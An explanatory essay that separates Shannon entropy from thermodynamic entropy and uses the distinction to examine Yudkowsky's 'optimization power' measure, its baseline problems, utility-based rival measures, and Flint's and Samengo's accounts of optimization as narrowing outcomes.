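# Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy in descriptions of optimizers as entropy reducers

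## Two quantities called entropy

An optimizer is any process that steers events toward a small set of outcomes that rank high on some scale of preference. Examples include a chess program, a thermostat and a person tidying a room. Descriptions of optimizers often move from the claim that an outcome was improbable to the claim that the agent lowered entropy, and from there to the claim that the agent works against the second law of thermodynamics.

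The sentence about improbability concerns a set of alternatives and the probabilities someone assigns to them, and its truth does not depend on physics. The sentence about the second law concerns heat, temperature and molecules. The word "entropy" links the two sentences, but it names two different quantities. Thermodynamic entropy is a property of physical systems, measured in joules per kelvin, and under the second law its total does not decrease in an isolated system. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution over any set of alternatives, measured in bits, and no law of nature prevents it from decreasing. The two quantities have the same formula, and under one condition they also have the same value. Arguments that move from improbable outcomes to the second law usually omit that condition.

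Some published writing does confuse the two entropies. In *Entropy and Disorder?*, Schwarz reports having often read that tidying a room means working against the second law. Schwarz cites as an example a calculation by the physicist Robert Mills, in which putting 10^20 toys back on the shelf lowers the entropy of the cosmos by 0.02 joules per kelvin (J/K). Mills added that the person tidying raises total entropy by much more than that, so the second law is not violated. Schwarz doubted the 0.02 J/K figure itself, and the definitions support that doubt.

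### Thermodynamic entropy

Rudolf Clausius introduced the word "entropy" in the 1860s for a quantity that engineers could calculate from heat and temperature alone, without reference to order, disorder or probability. When a system takes in a little heat dQ at absolute temperature T, slowly enough that the process could equally run backward, its entropy rises by dQ/T. For a larger change, one adds up the increments. *Elusive Entropy*, a post on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, gives the example of warming one kilogram of water by 10 K, which takes 41,840 joules. If the water starts at 293 K, dividing each increment of heat by the temperature at which it arrives gives a total gain of about 140 J/K. The same sum from absolute zero to room temperature gives something like 1000 J/K for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

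Ludwig Boltzmann connected this quantity to molecules. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, explains the idea with a gas in a box. A microstate of the gas is a full specification of it: the position and momentum of every particle. Each microstate is one point in an abstract "phase space", which has six dimensions per particle. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that look alike in some chosen large-scale respect, such as how much gas there is in each region of the box. The size of that set is its phase volume, W, and Boltzmann's entropy is

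S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 J/K. In quantum mechanics a count of distinct states takes the place of the volume.

Suppose a partition confines the gas to the left half of the box, and someone removes the partition. Each particle now has twice the room, so the phase volume of N particles grows by a factor of 2^N. The entropy grows by Nk ln 2, which is about 0.00096 J/K for 10^20 particles. Clausius's recipe gives the same figure. A gas that doubles its volume slowly at constant temperature while pushing a piston takes in heat NkT ln 2, and dividing by T gives Nk ln 2.

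The choice of macrostates involves some judgement. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) concede in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* that "looking macroscopically the same" has no unique precise definition, but they argue that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows.

J. Willard Gibbs gave a more general formula, which assigns a probability p_i to each microstate i:

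S = −k Σ p_i ln p_i.

If all W microstates are equally probable, each p_i is 1/W and the sum equals k ln W. Otherwise, the formula weights each microstate by its probability.

Physicists still disagree about whether Boltzmann's or Gibbs's entropy formula is the right one. Boltzmann's entropy belongs to an individual system and Gibbs's to a probability distribution, and Goldstein and colleagues object that a gas has a definite microstate but does not "have" a distribution. The probabilities could represent an observer's ignorance or the variation left by a preparation procedure, and the entropy depends on that choice. Goldstein and colleagues hold that away from equilibrium only Boltzmann's version corresponds to thermodynamic entropy. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, had defended Gibbs, showing that a formula Boltzmann built from the distribution of single particles gives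 wrong values whenever forces between the particles matter. The disagreement is limited, because Jaynes accepted S = k ln W, and Goldstein and colleagues treat the single-particle formula as a special case of it. For a large system in equilibrium, meaning one whose large-scale properties have stopped changing, the Boltzmann and Gibbs entropies are equal to leading order.

### Shannon entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, sought to measure how much information a source of messages produces. He started from a list of possible events with known probabilities and looked for a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The measure had to vary continuously with the probabilities, increase with the number of events when all are equally likely, and give the same total whether a choice is made at once or in stages. For example, a choice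 among three events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made at once, or by tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, making a further choice at odds of two to one. The coin contributes 1 bit and the further choice contributes half of 0.918 bits, for a total of 1.459 bits, which matches the direct calculation.

Only functions of the form H = −K Σ p_i log p_i meet the three requirements. The constant K sets the unit. With K = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. Shannon put little weight on this theorem and thought the real justification of the definition lay in its consequences. One consequence is that, for large N, a source that emits N symbols behaves for most purposes as if it had only 2^(HN) possible messages, all equally likely.

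The alternatives can be letters, coin tosses, weather reports or the outcomes of a plan. Tribus and McIrvine (1971), in *Energy and Information*, stress that the measure depends on a well-defined question and on what a person already knows about it. The information in a message is the drop in uncertainty it causes, so a message that repeats what the receiver already knew contains none.

The same article is the origin of a famous story about the name, which Tribus had asked Shannon about in 1961. According to Tribus, Shannon had considered "information" and then "uncertainty" before the mathematician John von Neumann proposed "entropy". Von Neumann argued that the function already had that name in statistical mechanics, and that the word would help Shannon win arguments because nobody knew what it meant.

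Shannon later denied the story when Price (1984) asked him about it in a taped conversation, saying he was "quite sure" that no such exchange with von Neumann had taken place. Price also pointed out that a cryptography report Shannon wrote in 1945 already used the word and likened the quantity to statistical mechanics, at a time when, Price believed, the two men were not in touch. Neither point is conclusive, because Shannon was looking back about four decades and the report rules out only a conversation after 1945, including one on the 1949 date given in *Elusive Entropy*. Von Neumann certainly commented on the connection at some point, since Weaver (1949) credits him with tracing Shannon's work back to Boltzmann's remark that entropy is related to "missing information", but the quip itself rests on one man's report.

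Shannon's 1948 paper is a firmer source for the link between the two quantities. He remarked there that H has the form of entropy in certain formulations of statistical mechanics, where p_i is the probability that a system is in cell i of its phase space.

### When the two formulas give the same number

Side by side, the formulas differ in a constant, in the base of the logarithm and in what the index i may range over.

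| | Gibbs | Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | S = −k Σ p_i ln p_i | H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i |
| The index i ranges over | the microstates of a physical system | any set of alternatives |
| Unit | joules per kelvin | bits |

The natural logarithm of a number is ln 2 (about 0.693) times its base-2 logarithm. So if both formulas use the same probabilities over the same microstates, S = (k ln 2) × H. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 9.57 × 10^-24 J/K, and one joule per kelvin corresponds to about 10^23 bits.

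Everyday thermodynamic entropies are very large numbers when converted to bits. Baez (2024), in *What Is Entropy?*, sets out to explain why hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has an entropy of about 23 bits per molecule. One mole of hydrogen (two grams) therefore has an entropy of roughly 1.4 × 10^25 bits, or 130 J/K. Baez describes entropy as the information about a situation that we do not have but could in principle learn. Some physicists go further and hold that the two entropies are a single concept.

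Multiplying a Shannon entropy in bits by k ln 2 gives a thermodynamic entropy only if the probabilities form the equilibrium distribution over all the microstates of a physical system. For an isolated system of fixed energy, that distribution gives every available microstate the same probability. For a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, it is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a microstate with energy E_i is proportional to exp(−E_i/kT).

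Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy agree for a system with two microstates, one with zero energy and the other with energy kT. The Boltzmann distribution gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, so the Shannon entropy is 0.840 bits, which converts to 8.04 × 10^-24 J/K. Thermodynamic entropy is the average energy minus the free energy (the part available for work at constant temperature), divided by T. The average energy is 0.269 kT and the free energy is −0.313 kT, so the entropy is 0.582 k, which is also 8.04 × 10^-24 J/K.

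Gao, Gallicchio and Roitberg (2019), in *The Generalized Boltzmann Distribution is the Only Distribution...*, proved the converse, that the two entropies are equal only if the distribution is of this kind. The argument is short for a system of fixed volume and particle number.

1. Let the probabilities shift by small amounts dp_i. The system's average energy changes by Σ E_i dp_i, and with the volume fixed that change is heat.
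2. By Clausius's definition, heat taken in reversibly equals T dS.
3. If S is the Gibbs sum, then T dS equals −kT Σ ln p_i dp_i. The leftover term vanishes because the shifts add up to zero.
4. The expressions in steps 1 and 3 agree for every possible shift only if ln p_i equals −E_i/kT plus a constant, and that is the Boltzmann distribution.

Their full theorem covers systems that also exchange particles or volume with their surroundings. It assumes that the probabilities depend only on quantities such as energy, particle number and temperature, and that measured values are averages over the distribution. Jaynes had already shown that the Gibbs sum of any non-equilibrium distribution is smaller than the entropy a laboratory would measure, because the equilibrium distribution has the largest Gibbs sum of all distributions with the same average energy.

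### A deck of cards

A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10^67. If a thorough shuffle makes them all equally likely, the order has a Shannon entropy of log₂(52!), or about 226 bits. Multiplying by k ln 2 gives 2.2 × 10^-21 J/K, about the entropy of ten molecules of hydrogen.

The cardboard also has thermodynamic entropy, something like 100 J/K for a 100-gram deck at 1000 J/K per kilogram, whatever the order of the cards. Warming the deck by a millionth of a degree adds around 3 × 10^-7 J/K, more than a hundred trillion times the shuffle's Shannon entropy converted to J/K.

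Apart from the problem of size, the converted 226 bits do not measure a thermodynamic entropy. A card order is not a microstate of the deck. Each order is compatible with a vast number of arrangements and motions of the molecules in the cardboard, and that number is the same for every order. The order is also not in equilibrium with anything, because heat never moves a deck on a table from one order to another.

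*Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms* (Lambert, 1999), written for chemistry teachers, calls the belief that shuffling raises the thermodynamic entropy of the cards the most widespread error in chemistry and physics texts. Lambert borrows a test from the chemist K. G. Denbigh, under which a process changes physical entropy only if it involves a reversible heat effect or a change in the number of accessible energy states. Moving cards around involves neither. Entropy does rise in the muscles of the person shuffling, where chemical energy turns into heat. Do the Math offers a similar test, which is to cool each arrangement of an object to absolute zero and compare the energy needed to warm it back up. That energy is the same for two orders of one deck.

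Lambert puts the change in the cards' thermodynamic entropy at exactly zero. Do the Math is a little more careful, calculating that 10,000 grains of salt and 10,000 grains of coffee would gain about 10^-19 J/K on mixing if something kept the grains moving enough to trade places in the time that interests us. Without such agitation, the term has no observable meaning. The entropy of the cards is therefore also best described as "practically unchanged".

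Tribus and McIrvine find that mixing half a mole each of two isotopes of a gas raises the entropy by about 6 J/K, or 6 × 10^23 bits, one for each atom that somebody would have to sort. The conversion is legitimate here because the atoms move through all the mixed arrangements, which are among the gas's microstates at equilibrium.

Mills's toys are the same kind of case as the cards. Divided among 10^20 toys, 0.02 J/K is 2 × 10^-22 J/K per toy. That is k ln 2 times 21 bits, the uncertainty about a toy that could be in any of two million places on the floor. Toys on a floor do not drift among those places, so the 0.02 J/K is not a loss of thermodynamic entropy, just as the converted 226 bits are not a gain.

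Shannon entropy can also change while the order of the cards stays the same. When a dealer reads through a shuffled deck, the dealer's uncertainty about the order drops from 226 bits to zero, while that of a player who cannot see the cards stays at 226. The cards have the same thermodynamic entropy for both.

### What the second law covers

According to the second law, the total thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not decrease. Clausius's 1865 wording, quoted by Goldstein and colleagues, applies the law to the whole universe, whose entropy "tends to a maximum". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* gives the two standard versions that do not mention entropy. In Kelvin's version, no process has the sole effect of converting heat from a source at uniform temperature completely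 into work. In Clausius's, no process has the sole effect of transferring heat from a colder body to a hotter one.

Refrigerators don't violate the law, because moving heat from cold to hot is not their "sole" effect. They also use work. If a refrigerator removes 1000 joules of heat from an interior at 275 K, the interior loses 3.64 J/K of entropy. The kitchen, at 295 K, must gain at least that much entropy, so it must take in at least 1073 joules, and the motor must supply the extra 73 as work. The food loses entropy, but the total does not fall. The Sun loses entropy too. Each joule that leaves its surface at 5800 K carries away 0.17 millijoules per kelvin, according to Do the Math, and adds 3.3 when the Earth absorbs it at 300 K.

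Jaynes derived the law for a thermally isolated system in a few lines, using the inequality about Gibbs sums. The system starts in equilibrium, where the Gibbs sum equals the measured entropy. A piston then moves, or a magnetic field varies, without any heat entering or leaving. The Gibbs sum stays constant because the laws of mechanics preserve phase volume. When the system settles into a new equilibrium, its measured entropy is at least as large as the Gibbs sum of the distribution that evolved from the initial one, and therefore at least as large as the original entropy.

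The second law of thermodynamics has exceptions in principle, and Boltzmann called it "merely a statistical law". Ten gas particles in a box will all be in the left half about one time in a thousand, and the gas's Boltzmann entropy drops whenever that happens. For 10^20 particles the chance is one in 2^(10^20), so the expected wait is vastly longer than the age of the universe.

Shannon entropy is subject to no such law. For the order of a deck of cards, it rises when someone shuffles the deck and falls when someone looks at the cards. One of Shannon's inequalities shows that, on average, learning the value of one variable never increases the uncertainty about another.

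## Optimization power: how improbable an outcome this good would be

Optimization power measures how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one reached would be if nothing had steered events toward it. Like Shannon entropy, it is expressed in bits, but unlike Shannon or thermodynamic entropy, it depends on which outcomes are preferred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sketched the measure in September 2008 in *Optimization* and set it out more fully a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

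### The definition

The calculation has four steps.

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best according to the agent's preferences. Ties may occur.
2. Choose a reference measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest choice is to count each one once.
3. Add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, including that outcome itself. Divide by the total weight of all outcomes.
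4. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over that share.

In symbols, the optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = log₂ (1 / P(outcomes at least as good as x)),

where P is the share from step 3. With eight equally weighted outcomes and no ties, the best one scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well. A score of 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

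An outcome just below the best one can score much lower. If someone wants as many heads as possible from ten fair coins, ten heads score 10 bits. Nine heads score only 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1024 possible sequences have nine heads or more.

### Scoring a Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions reachable by turning its faces. If every position counts equally and only the solved one is good enough, solving the cube scores 65.2 bits. Altair (2022) gives the same figure in *Introduction to abstract entropy* for the number of bits it takes to specify a random position.

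A player might also rank positions by how many quarter turns they are from the solved one. Twelve positions are one quarter turn away, so 13 positions, including the solved one, are at least that good. Stopping one turn short therefore scores 61.5 bits.

The same cube gets a different score under a different preference. A child who only wants the white layer finished, with its side colors matching, would be happy with any of 1.67 billion positions, so for that child a fully solved cube scores 34.6 bits.

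Suppose somebody photographs a scrambled cube and later wants exactly that position back. Restoring it scores 65.2 bits, the same as solving the cube. The plastic has the same thermodynamic entropy in both positions, just as a deck of cards has the same thermodynamic entropy in any order. The 65.2 bits depend on the outcome, the preference and the reference measure together, so examining the cube alone is not enough to calculate them.

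The problem with this freedom is that anyone can invent a preference after the fact. If you flip a coin 30 times and declare that somebody wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the result scores 30 bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answered that a claim about what a mind wants must shorten the description of what happens, including what happens later. Specifying which scrambled position the owner of the photograph wants takes about 65 bits, as many as the claim then saves. The claim "she wants it solved" takes a few words and predicts the final position of every cube she picks up.

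### Why the score is not an entropy

The log of one over an event's probability is called its surprisal. Altair's unfinished *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) identifies optimization power as the surprisal of getting an outcome ranked at least as high as the actual one. Unlike Shannon entropy, which averages surprisal over a whole distribution, optimization power is the surprisal of a single event. That event is a set of outcomes, only one of which happened.

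The average score is not a Shannon entropy either. If someone picks at random among eight equally likely outcomes, the Shannon entropy of the pick is 3 bits, but its average optimization power is 1.09 bits. Altair noticed that a random state has an even chance of ranking in the top half, and so scores about one bit by default. He was unsure how to feel about this, since it seems an average state should score zero.

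Optimization power is also not a thermodynamic entropy. None of the four steps involves energy or temperature, and the outcomes need not be physical microstates.

Yudkowsky nevertheless described his measure as the entropy "of something", and proposed the name "negentropy of the system relative to a preference ordering". Negentropy is the amount by which an entropy falls short of its maximum. The name is exact when all outcomes count equally. Someone who knows nothing about a Rubik's cube's position has an uncertainty of 65.2 bits. Someone who knows only that the cube is at most one quarter turn from solved has an uncertainty of log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. The difference, 61.5 bits, is the score for leaving the cube one quarter turn from solved. Altair's draft also describes the score as the negentropy of the macrostate "at least as good as x".

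The 3.7 bits describe a person's partial knowledge, not the cube itself. The "macrostate" here is a set of cube positions, not a set of microstates of the plastic.

When the reference measure is uneven, the score can be positive even though uncertainty rises. Say a cat sleeps in its basket on 90 percent of nights, on the sofa on 5 percent and in the bath on 5 percent. Its owner wants it to sleep anywhere but the basket, and puts the basket away. The share of outcomes that are good enough is 0.1, so the result scores 3.3 bits of optimization power. The Shannon entropy of the cat's location rises by 0.43 bits, from 0.57 bits to 1 bit, because the sofa and the bath are now the only options and are equally likely.

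The score always equals the relative entropy between the reference distribution and the same distribution restricted to the good outcomes. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another, and it can be large whether uncertainty rises or falls.

### "Can easily decrease"

Yudkowsky added that the entropy of a system relative to a preference ordering, unlike thermodynamic entropy, "can easily decrease", meaning just that things can get better by the standard of the ordering. He is right that they can, but the contrast with thermodynamic entropy holds only for the total entropy of an isolated system, since food in a refrigerator loses thermodynamic entropy too. The second law does not apply to Yudkowsky's quantity, so it can fall freely.

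Optimization power and thermodynamic entropy can also rise together. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a critique of measures that use only a ranking, gives the example of ranking the states of a gas by entropy, with higher entropy counted as better. The gas then moves up the ranking without any agent.

Suppose ten gas particles start in the left half of a box, and a person prefers the most even split. Every possible outcome is at least as good as the starting state, so it scores 0 bits. Of the 1024 ways to distribute the particles between the halves, 252 put five on each side, so an even split scores 2.0 bits. Going from the starting state to an even split raises the number of arrangements in the macrostate from 1 to 252, which increases its Boltzmann entropy by k ln 252, or 5.5k. For a person who wants all ten particles on the left, the starting state would score 10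 bits and the even split less than 1 bit.

In the same passage, Yudkowsky connected his measure to physics with the example of an agent that forces a switch into one position but releases a photon of waste heat in doing so. He remarked that trades of this sort are most of what life does. These are claims about physical entropy, and they need a separate argument because the definition of optimization power does not imply them.

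Other writers have borrowed more vocabulary from physics. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* calls its variant of the measure "work", though it isn't measured in units of energy, and uses "macrostate" for a configuration together with all those the process would accept in its place. Altair's 2022 post includes the phrase "optimization is a decrease in entropy" and a warning that it hides innumerable subtleties. The cat is a counterexample to the phrase if "entropy" means the Shannon entropy of the outcome, and the gas is one if it means thermodynamic entropy.

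### What to count as improbable

Yudkowsky's posts describe the reference measure in two ways. One is to count all possible states equally, so that the score reflects how rarely a random selection would do as well. The other is to use the probabilities that would hold without optimization. A LessWrong wiki summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* includes only the second.

The two baselines can give completely different scores. If all positions count equally, a solved cube scores 65.2 bits, even if someone only left it on a shelf. Against the baseline of what would have happened without that person, the score is 0 bits, because the cube would have stayed solved anyway. A scrambled cube left alone has practically no chance of solving itself, so against this second baseline a player who solves it scores far more than 65.2 bits, and the score is infinite if that chance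 is exactly zero.

A commenter in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several proposals, gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The robot does the same thing in each case, but its score depends on the probability assigned to a tidy room. If the room would have been tidy without the robot with probability 1/2048, the robot scores 11 bits. Treating "tidy" and "untidy" as equally likely gives 1 bit. Counting every way to place 20 objects in 50 possible spots each, with exactly one tidy arrangement, gives 113 bits. If a conscientious housemate would have tidied the room half the time, the score against the no-robot baseline is 1 bit.

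Even counting therefore depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* makes this point about the common description of optimization as moving from a large region to a small target. Calling the target "small" assumes that all states are equally probable, but what matters is the target's probability, not the number of states in it.

The no-agent baseline depends on what the observer knows, and the score falls as the observer assumes more. Altair's draft gives the example of space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of craters. This surprises an observer who expects a probe to stay near its landing spot, but an observer who knows about the craters expects it and finds almost no optimization. For a rocket that returns samples to Earth, the baseline could be every point in the space between the planets, or only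 the orbits that the rocket's fuel allows.

The reference measure is less arbitrary when an optimizer chooses from an explicit set of options. *Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) distinguishes between processes that select from a given set and processes that control events as they unfold. If a program chooses among a million listed designs, the set and the criterion are explicit, and one can compare the chosen design with a random one. A controller takes only one path through the world, so to score it, somebody has to decide which other paths were possible and what an unoptimized one would look like, and perhaps also infer what the controller was aiming at.

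Critics in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to a measure of power that depends on an observer's beliefs. One argued that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything, because nothing would surprise them. The reply was that the probability is conditional on the robot being absent, so learning more about the actual world does not drive the score to zero. One can also avoid imagined worlds by running an experiment in which the same messy room is left once with the robot and once without it.

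This reply answers the objection that, with full knowledge, nothing would count as an optimizer, but the score still depends on more than the robot. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score for the same person with the same wish largely reflects the surroundings. The experiment also does not settle how to run the control, and the result depends on whether the room without the robot contains the housemate.

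One way to credit an agent only for what it changed is to subtract the starting state's score from the final state's. Altair calls this "relative optimization". A player who finishes a cube that was one quarter turn from solved gets 65.2 − 61.5 = 3.7 bits. A player who leaves a solved cube alone gets 0 bits, even with all positions counted equally.

### Effort and evidence

The measure does not reflect how hard an outcome was to find. Commenters on both of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts complained about this, and one noted that if time and resources do not matter, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every option. Another compared two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. The highest points of both can score the same, even though walking uphill is enough to reach the first and finding the second takes a much wider search.

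Yudkowsky accepted the distinction. He wanted to measure only how small a target was, since how hard it is to find depends on the mind searching for it. In *Optimization* he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as efficient optimization. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) argued that resource use already counts implicitly, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves less. That holds if the ranking covers everything the system might have done with the time and computing power, but not if it covers only the answer to one problem. The same discussion mentions a more practical alternative, AIQ, a test by the researcher Shane Legg that averages an agent's reward over many randomly generated environments.

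The score can also mislead when used as evidence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky wrote that it "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter replied that it has the same flaw as the p-value, which is the probability, under chance alone, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Evidence depends on how probable the actual event is under each hypothesis. Suppose that any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, and the observed outcome scores 10 bits. Chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1024 tries, but an optimizer would have produced a better one. The outcome is therefore evidence that no optimizer was present.

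### Rival measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that the second-best outcome of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. This requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number should not change a sensible measure.

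A ranking of outcomes also isn't enough to choose between gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability to one that reaches the second-best outcome 99 percent of the time and the fourth-best 1 percent of the time. If these are the only four outcomes and all count equally, the average optimization power is 1.21 bits for the first agent and 0.99 bits for the second. But if the outcomes have utilities of 100, 99, 1 and 0, the first agent's average utility is 50.5 and the second's is about 98.

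*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring in utilities by measuring each outcome from the worst one. It then takes the share of the baseline's expected utility, above that worst level, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converts the share to bits as before. The post rejects this formula because it depends on the worst outcome, even one that cannot happen. Three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 99 and 100 show the effect. Reaching the best one scores 0.99 bits. If somebody adds an impossible outcome with a utility of minus a million, the score becomes 1.58 bits. (The post describes the effect as an arbitrarily large loss of credit, but the formula actually moves toward Yudkowsky's original score.)

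The formula also fails the test that motivated it. The table gives the results of several measures in two cases where an agent reaches the middle of three equally likely outcomes. That outcome is nearly the best in one case and nearly the worst in the other.

| Measure | Utilities 0, 99, 100 | Utilities 0, 1, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Utility-weighted share | 0 bits | 0 bits |
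| Standard deviations above the baseline average | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| Fraction of the greatest possible gain over the baseline average | 0.97 | −0.49 |
| Regret (shortfall from the best possible result) | 1 | 99 |

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed the measures in the third and fourth rows, and a participant in *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) suggested regret. All three separate the two cases, but none is measured in bits. Regret also changes with the unit of utility. The standard-deviation measure works only if the baseline has a finite spread, and the fraction of the greatest gain works only if utility has a maximum.

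The post also considers a way of writing utilities as probabilities that the researcher John Wentworth proposed. In this method, an extra bit is an extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the gap in bits between any two actions.

A theorem of von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explains why the measures that respond to utility stop resembling information. Suppose a measure averages over uncertain outcomes, is zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and rises whenever expected utility rises. It must then rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does, so by the theorem it can only be the utility function with a different zero and unit. The standard-deviation measure and the fraction of the greatest gain are both of this kind. Yudkowsky's measure is an exception only because it can fall when expected utility rises, as the two gambles show.

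## Narrowing the range of outcomes, and the information it takes

Optimization power scores a single outcome. Steering can also be described over many runs of the same process, by whether a wide range of starting points leads to a narrow range of end points. A self-driving car fits this description if it reaches the same parking lot from anywhere in the city.

Outcome entropy is the Shannon entropy of the variable an agent tries to control. If X is the variable before the agent acts and X′ is the same variable afterward, the reduction H(X) − H(X′) measures how much the agent narrows the range of outcomes. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to start in any of eight depots, and a courier always takes it to depot 5. The entropy of the parcel's location falls from 3 bits to 0.

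### Narrow outcomes and good outcomes

If the company that owns the parcel wants it in depot 5 and all depots are weighted equally, the parcel's arrival there also counts as 3 bits of optimization power. Small changes to the example make the two numbers differ.

| What the courier does | What the company wants | Change in outcome entropy | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the parcel from a random depot to depot 5 | Depot 5 | −3 bits | 3 bits |
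| Takes the parcel from a random depot to depot 5 | Any depot except 5 | −3 bits | 0 bits |
| Takes the parcel from depot 1, where everyone knows it is, to depot 5 | Depot 5 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Takes the parcel from depot 1 to a depot chosen with an eight-sided die | A location that thieves cannot guess | +3 bits | 0 bits |

A courier with the wrong address narrows the range of outcomes as much as one with the right address, because the formula for entropy does not include preferences. A courier who moves a parcel from one known place to another does what the company wants without narrowing the range. If the company wants a parcel sent to a random depot, a courier who rolls a die to choose the depot succeeds by widening the range. Optimization power does not measure that success either, because it is based on a ranking of single outcomes, and the company's preference is about the probability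 distribution over depots, not about any one depot.

### Broad basins and small targets

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimization in terms of the narrowing of outcomes. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the "basin of attraction", even if disturbed along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² at the guess, and moves the guess a little way downhill, repeatedly. If somebody changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Negative guesses are outside this basin because they lead to −1.414 instead. Another example is a building crew in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a few walls overnight, the crew replaces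 them and ends up with the same house. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system in this sense, since moving one ball a few inches changes where they all come to rest.

Flint treats the system as a whole, without dividing it into an agent and the thing it acts on. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley therefore counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint contrasts this with Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how improbable the final configuration is, not on what would have happened after a disturbance.

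The definition is closely related to outcome entropy. If the start is equally likely to be any of N configurations and the process ends in one of M targets, the outcome entropy falls by at least log₂(N/M) bits. For a ball that is equally likely to start in any of 64 places in the valley and always ends at the bottom, it falls by 6 bits. If the ball always starts in the same place, the entropy doesn't fall, but the valley is still an optimizing system because the definition covers starts and disturbances that never occur. The definition also doesn't rank outcomes, so the courier with the wrong address fits it as long as the courier reliably reaches depot 5.

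Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed. A closed physical system cannot shrink its phase volume, so the basin and the target must be sets of large-scale configurations, such as positions of a ball, rather than microstates.

A reader asked Flint about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. The rock perfectly satisfies a utility function that gives every configuration the same value. Flint replied that the degree of optimization could depend on the size of the target relative to the basin. For the rock, the target and the basin are the same set, so the degree is zero. Flint then raised a harder case, in which utility is proportional to entropy. Every physical system would then be an optimizer, and thermodynamics would guarantee its success.

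Comparing the sizes of the basin and the target also handles this case, at least roughly. Suppose the basin is all 1024 ways to distribute ten gas particles between the halves of a box, and the target is any split from three-seven to seven-three. The target contains 912 of the 1024 arrangements, so it is only 0.17 bits smaller than the basin. With 10^20 particles, even a very narrow band around the even split contains nearly every arrangement, so the degree of optimization is practically zero even though the gas evolves toward its target.

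### Whether every fall in entropy has a goal

Samengo (2017) argued in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that goal-directed behavior and entropy reduction correspond one to one.

Reaching a goal lowers entropy because many initial states lead to one final state, or to a few. When DNA replicates, scattered nucleotides end up in one particular sequence. A dog's bone ends up buried and a football ends up in the goal, wherever they started.

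This is true of the examples, but not of all goals. The courier with the die has a goal and raises the entropy. A night guard who has to keep a painting on its wall also has a goal, but the entropy of the painting's location is zero before and after the shift. Samengo can exclude such cases, because the essay uses "goal-oriented" only for behavior that brings many starting states to a pursued end. The first half is then true by definition, but only for goals of that kind. The guard's effect appears only in comparison with an unguarded painting, whose location would have become more uncertain.

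If a process reduces entropy, an observer can always name the narrow range of final states as its goal, but Samengo requires evidence that the entropy fell. Seeing a car make one trip is not enough. The observer has to see it reach the same destination from many starting points and in varying traffic.

Even with that condition, the second half is easy to satisfy because the observer infers the goal from the result, which is again the problem of preferences invented after the fact. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley flows into the same lake, so the lake would count as the rain's goal.

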